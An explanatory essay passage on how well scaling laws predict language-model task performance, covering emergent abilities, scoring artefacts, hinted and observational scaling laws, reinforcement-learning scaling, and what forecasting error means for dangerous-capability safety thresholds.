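The text used to measure loss can change which training data looks better. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) compared models trained on two large collections of text, C4 and RedPajama. Among models with the same loss on C4's text, those trained on RedPajama did better on CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation. When loss was measured on program code instead, the models trained on C4 did better at equal loss. One likely reason is that RedPajama includes code, so models trained on it predict code well without being any better at conversation.

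Even with a reliable curve from loss to task success, a small error in predicted loss can produce a large error in predicted success. If success rises steadily from 10 to 70 per cent as loss falls from 2.05 to 1.95, a forecast that is off by 0.02 in loss will be off by 12 percentage points in success.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Success rates can also stay flat for a long time as loss falls, then climb steeply. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers, the smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero, and scores then jumped at about 2 × 10²² training operations. Scores for LaMDA, another family of models, didn't jump until 10²³.

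Anyone extrapolating from the small models' scores would have predicted continued failure. People made this kind of mistake with Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that its design or training method might be to blame. A later model, PaLM, succeeded with a similar design and about eight times as much computing power.

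In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the tests. Suppose a task has ten steps, a model has the same chance of getting each step right, and one mistake ruins the result:

| Success on each step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

A model that improves from 50 to 70 per cent on each step has made a lot of progress, but it will still score close to zero on a test with a few dozen such tasks. If it then improves from 70 to 90 per cent, its score jumps from 3 to 35 per cent. In the last three rows, success on each step rises by 10 points and then 5, so progress seems to slow down, while success on the whole task rises by 24 points and then 25, so progress seems steady.

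The same problem of axes affects the Epoch index and time horizons. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that Schaeffer and colleagues found mostly smooth curves when they replaced all-or-nothing scores with continuous ones, though they accepted that some jumps might be real.

A jump on a graph needn't mean a jump inside the model. But an all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters, since someone who asks for a tax return wants the whole return to be correct. Predicting that score from a smooth curve for the individual steps also requires knowing how many steps there are, whether mistakes on different steps are related and whether the model can correct them. Wei and colleagues looked at six tasks with sudden jumps and found that small models gave the right answers steadily higher probabilities as model size increased, even while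 their scores stayed near chance. This didn't enable them to predict when the scores would rise.

Some jumps also remain when the scoring is continuous. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked the probability that models gave to the correct choice on two broad multiple-choice exams. This probability began to rise only after loss fell below a certain level. A model that knows nothing about a subject will give each of four choices a probability of about 25 per cent, and learning to spell or write grammatically won't change that.

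A limit in the model's design can also produce a jump. Language models process text through a stack of layers, and *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a model can't solve without a minimum number of layers. This jump is real, but anyone who knows the minimum can predict it, just as anyone who knows the melting point of ice can predict its sudden melting.

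Chance makes other jumps harder to predict. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) repeatedly trained small models to do addition, changing only the random numbers used in training. The results formed two separate clusters, even with a continuous score. If half of such runs reach 95 per cent and the other half reach only 5, a forecast of 50 per cent matches the average but misses every run by 45 points. A developer who can afford only one large run would need to know the odds of each outcome rather than the average.

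### How reliable are forecasts of task scores?

OpenAI also predicted how GPT-4 would do on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were accurate for most groups, although GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one. The method needs problems that the small models solve at least occasionally, because otherwise there is no success rate to extrapolate from.

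A task called Hindsight Neglect tests whether a model can judge if a bet was wise, regardless of whether it paid off. Larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones, so the trend suggested that GPT-4 would do poorly, but it did very well.

To find out how common such surprises are, Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study of scaling. Only 18, or 39 per cent, improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, results got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much or showed no trend. Small changes in the experiment could also affect the trend. Results on Commonsense QA, a multiple-choice test, rose and fell in one study but improved smoothly in another, which differed in details such as the number of answer choices.

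Lourie and colleagues counted a task as predictable only if it closely followed a simple trend, so their 39 per cent is not the chance that a careful forecast will succeed. Some tasks with no trend might have shown one over a wider range of models, as happened with BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions. In one study the models' losses were too similar to reveal any trend, but a study with a wider range showed a clearer one.

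A more favourable result comes from Apple. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped loss and predicted scores directly from computing power:

−log Q = A / C^α

Q is the share of questions a model answers correctly, after an adjustment for guessing on multiple-choice tests. A and α are constants for each benchmark. Suppose a model gets 20 per cent right. If enough extra computing power halves −log Q, the score rises to the square root of 0.2, or 45 per cent. Halving −log Q again raises the score to 67 per cent.

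Krajewski and colleagues trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and tested the formula on 12 benchmarks. For models trained with up to 6.7 times as much computing power as any used to fit it, the forecasts were off by an average of 2 percentage points. The largest error was 5.6 points, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

These results are compatible with those of Lourie and colleagues. The Apple researchers kept the training method and the ratio of data to parameters fixed, extended the curve only a short way and ignored any score less than 5 points above chance. Under those conditions, forecasts of common benchmarks work well. But developers often want to know about a task that all the small models fail, which leaves few or no scores to fit.

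### Giving the small models a hint

If three small models solve 0, 1 and 1 problems out of 100, a curve that stays flat fits about as well as one that is about to rise sharply. Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, avoided this ambiguity by making the problems easier in small steps. In one version, they showed the model a worked solution with some of the words hidden. With no hints, Delphi models trained with fewer than 10²² operations solved at most about 2 per cent of the GSM8K problems. With half the words visible, even models trained with a thousandth as many operations solved more than 7 per cent.

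The researchers then fitted a single formula that predicts performance from both computing power and the amount of help. They found that extra help has much the same effect as extra computing power, and that the ratio between the two is fairly steady. To predict how a large model will do on the original problems, they put its computing power into the formula and set the help to zero.

Their best forecast used a different kind of hint, in which a stronger model that could see the solution influenced the choice of each word. They used Delphi models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations to predict the score of a model trained with 1,000 times as many. The forecast was within 3 percentage points of the actual score of 25.9 per cent. An ordinary scaling law fitted to the same small models gave a forecast 13 points too low, and adding models trained with up to 10²² operations reduced the error only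 to 12 points.

Showing models parts of the solution reduced the median prediction error from 21 points to 4.3 across several model families and three benchmarks. The ordinary method sometimes failed completely. For example, it used the two smallest Qwen2.5 models to predict a score close to 100 per cent for the largest, which scored 12 per cent.

These tests were retrospective, because the large models already existed. Only Delphi's developers had designed their models as a scaling series. Chance differences between training runs also affected the predictions. When the researchers used one training run at each size instead of averaging several, the average error of their best method on Delphi rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points. The method also needs problems with reliable worked solutions, which will be harder to find as models reach the limits of what people can solve.

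A developer can also use information from other companies' models. In 2024 Yangjun Ruan and colleagues proposed a way to do this, called observational scaling laws, which *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) describes. They first summarised public models' benchmark results as a few shared capability factors, similar to the general factor that links scores across benchmarks. They then related computing power to these factors, and the factors to success on new tasks.

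Suppose one company needs 10²² operations to reach a certain level on these factors, and another needs 10²³ because its data is worse. If success on a task depends only on the factors, both companies' models will fall on the same curve, so a forecaster can combine their results. But this approach helps little with a task that none of the public models can do, or with a new kind of model that has a different mix of abilities.

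### When training continues with reinforcement learning

Scaling laws for loss describe pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now follow pretraining with a lot of reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Loss on ordinary text does not measure what this training is meant to improve.

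In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of mathematics problems a model solved as reinforcement learning progressed. The curve rises slowly, then quickly, and levels off at a ceiling. In their longest run, with a model of 8 billion parameters, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one processor running for an hour). Later results, up to 100,000 GPU-hours, followed the curve closely. Three shorter runs of the same method gave ceilings that agreed to within about 2 percentage points either way.

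This forecast is much easier than OpenAI's for GPT-4. It covers a doubling of computing power instead of a thousandfold increase, the model is already halfway through training, and the test problems came from the same collection as the training problems. A change of method can also change the ceiling. Using more precise arithmetic in one part of the model raised it from 52 to 61 per cent, and no curve fitted to the earlier method could have predicted that. Some methods that looked better at first had lower ceilings.

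*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports that models with lower loss after pretraining performed better after reinforcement learning. It also reports that this loss predicted performance after reinforcement learning more closely than performance before it. A developer might therefore be able to predict the loss first, then use it to predict the final performance, though the errors in the two predictions would add up.

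Reinforcement learning also provides a direct test of whether a better scale improves forecasts. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained programs other than language models to play two video games. The games' own points were a poor basis for prediction, so the researchers had every program play the same 1,024 levels and counted the higher score on each level as a win. They calculated Elo ratings from these wins, like those used in chess.

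The ratings rose by nearly the same amount with each tenfold increase in computing power. At ten times the computing power used in the original fit, the predicted ratings were off by about 40 points, the gap between two players when one wins 56 per cent of their games. At 100 times, the predictions were about 80 points too high, which corresponds to winning 61 per cent. Forecasts of the points scored in the games were much less accurate.

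A better scale therefore made prediction easier, but an Elo rating shows only how often a program would beat the others, not whether it can reach the next level of the game. A single rating also can't reveal that a program has given up one skill for another. In the game Craftax, for example, programs learned to enter a dungeon and stopped fighting enemies on the way, although fighting earned points. At that stage of training, a small program overtook a larger one.

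### Would a better scale make forecasts more accurate?

These results count against the claim that AI forecasts have no basis because capability has no unit. Earlier models' scores on a fixed set of problems can provide a basis for forecasting a new model's score on them. The claim is more convincing for a forecast that the next model will be "twice as capable".

The choice of scale still matters, as the Elo ratings show. Krajewski and colleagues found a simple law by using the logarithm of the score, and van Adrichem and colleagues found another by treating help as a substitute for computing power. In each case, researchers looked for a scale on which results follow a simple law, as physicists did for temperature, but they didn't need a general scale of capability.

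Even with a perfect scale, a developer could correctly predict that its next model will reach 180 and still not know whether the model could break into a power company's network. If no model has ever done that task, there are no results to show where it lies on the scale. In the same way, a thermometer can show that a furnace is at 1,500 kelvins, but not whether a new alloy will melt in it. Rating a task's demands from its description, as ADeLe does, might help, but ADeLe's ratings are least reliable for the hardest tasks.

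The other main obstacle is that developers keep changing how they build models. When they use a scaling law, they assume that the large model is a bigger version of the small ones. But between generations, a company may change its data, add a new kind of reinforcement learning or give the model better tools. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that models with similar amounts of pretraining differ widely in what they can do, partly because of such choices. It therefore examines the performance attainable with a given amount of computing power, rather than the performance of a typical model. This is more useful to anyone worried about danger, since users may later find better ways to bring out a model's abilities.

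### What this means for safety thresholds

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, ties stronger safeguards to higher levels of capability, up to Critical. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. On 1 September, when Astra had already been trained, OpenAI confirmed that it had reached that level.

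In 2023 OpenAI wrote that predicting capabilities was important for safety. It planned to record forecasts of various capabilities before starting to train large models, and hoped other developers would do the same. Such forecasts would be valuable because some safeguards take time to prepare. If a company discovers only after training that a model can carry out serious attacks, employees may already be using the model and thieves may already be trying to copy it.

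Dangerous abilities are unusually hard to forecast because they can matter while success rates are still close to zero. If a model succeeds in 1 per cent of its attempts to break into a certain kind of network, an attacker who can make 100 independent attempts has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A forecast with an average error of 4 percentage points, which is good for school mathematics, couldn't distinguish this model from a harmless one.

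Measuring such low rates is also expensive. van Adrichem and colleagues calculate that one attempt by a leading model at the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attacks costs about $3,000 to $5,000. A hundred attempts would cost $300,000 to $500,000, and a model with a 1 per cent success rate would still have a 37 per cent chance of failing every time. They suggest that hints could help. A tester could carry out the first part of a successful attack and measure how much of it the model needs before it can finish the rest. They have not yet tried this on dangerous capabilities.

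A developer can also test partly trained versions of a model, so that the forecast has to cover perhaps a doubling of computing power instead of a thousandfold increase. Khatri and colleagues' results suggest that forecasts over that range can be accurate while the method stays the same. Such forecasts would be less helpful if the dangerous ability appeared suddenly or depended on tools that the developer added after training.

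When forecasts and tests can't rule out a dangerous capability, a company can apply the stronger safeguards straight away. This doesn't require a scale of capability or an accurate forecast, but some models will be put under safeguards they turn out not to need. The worse the forecasts are, the more often that will happen.
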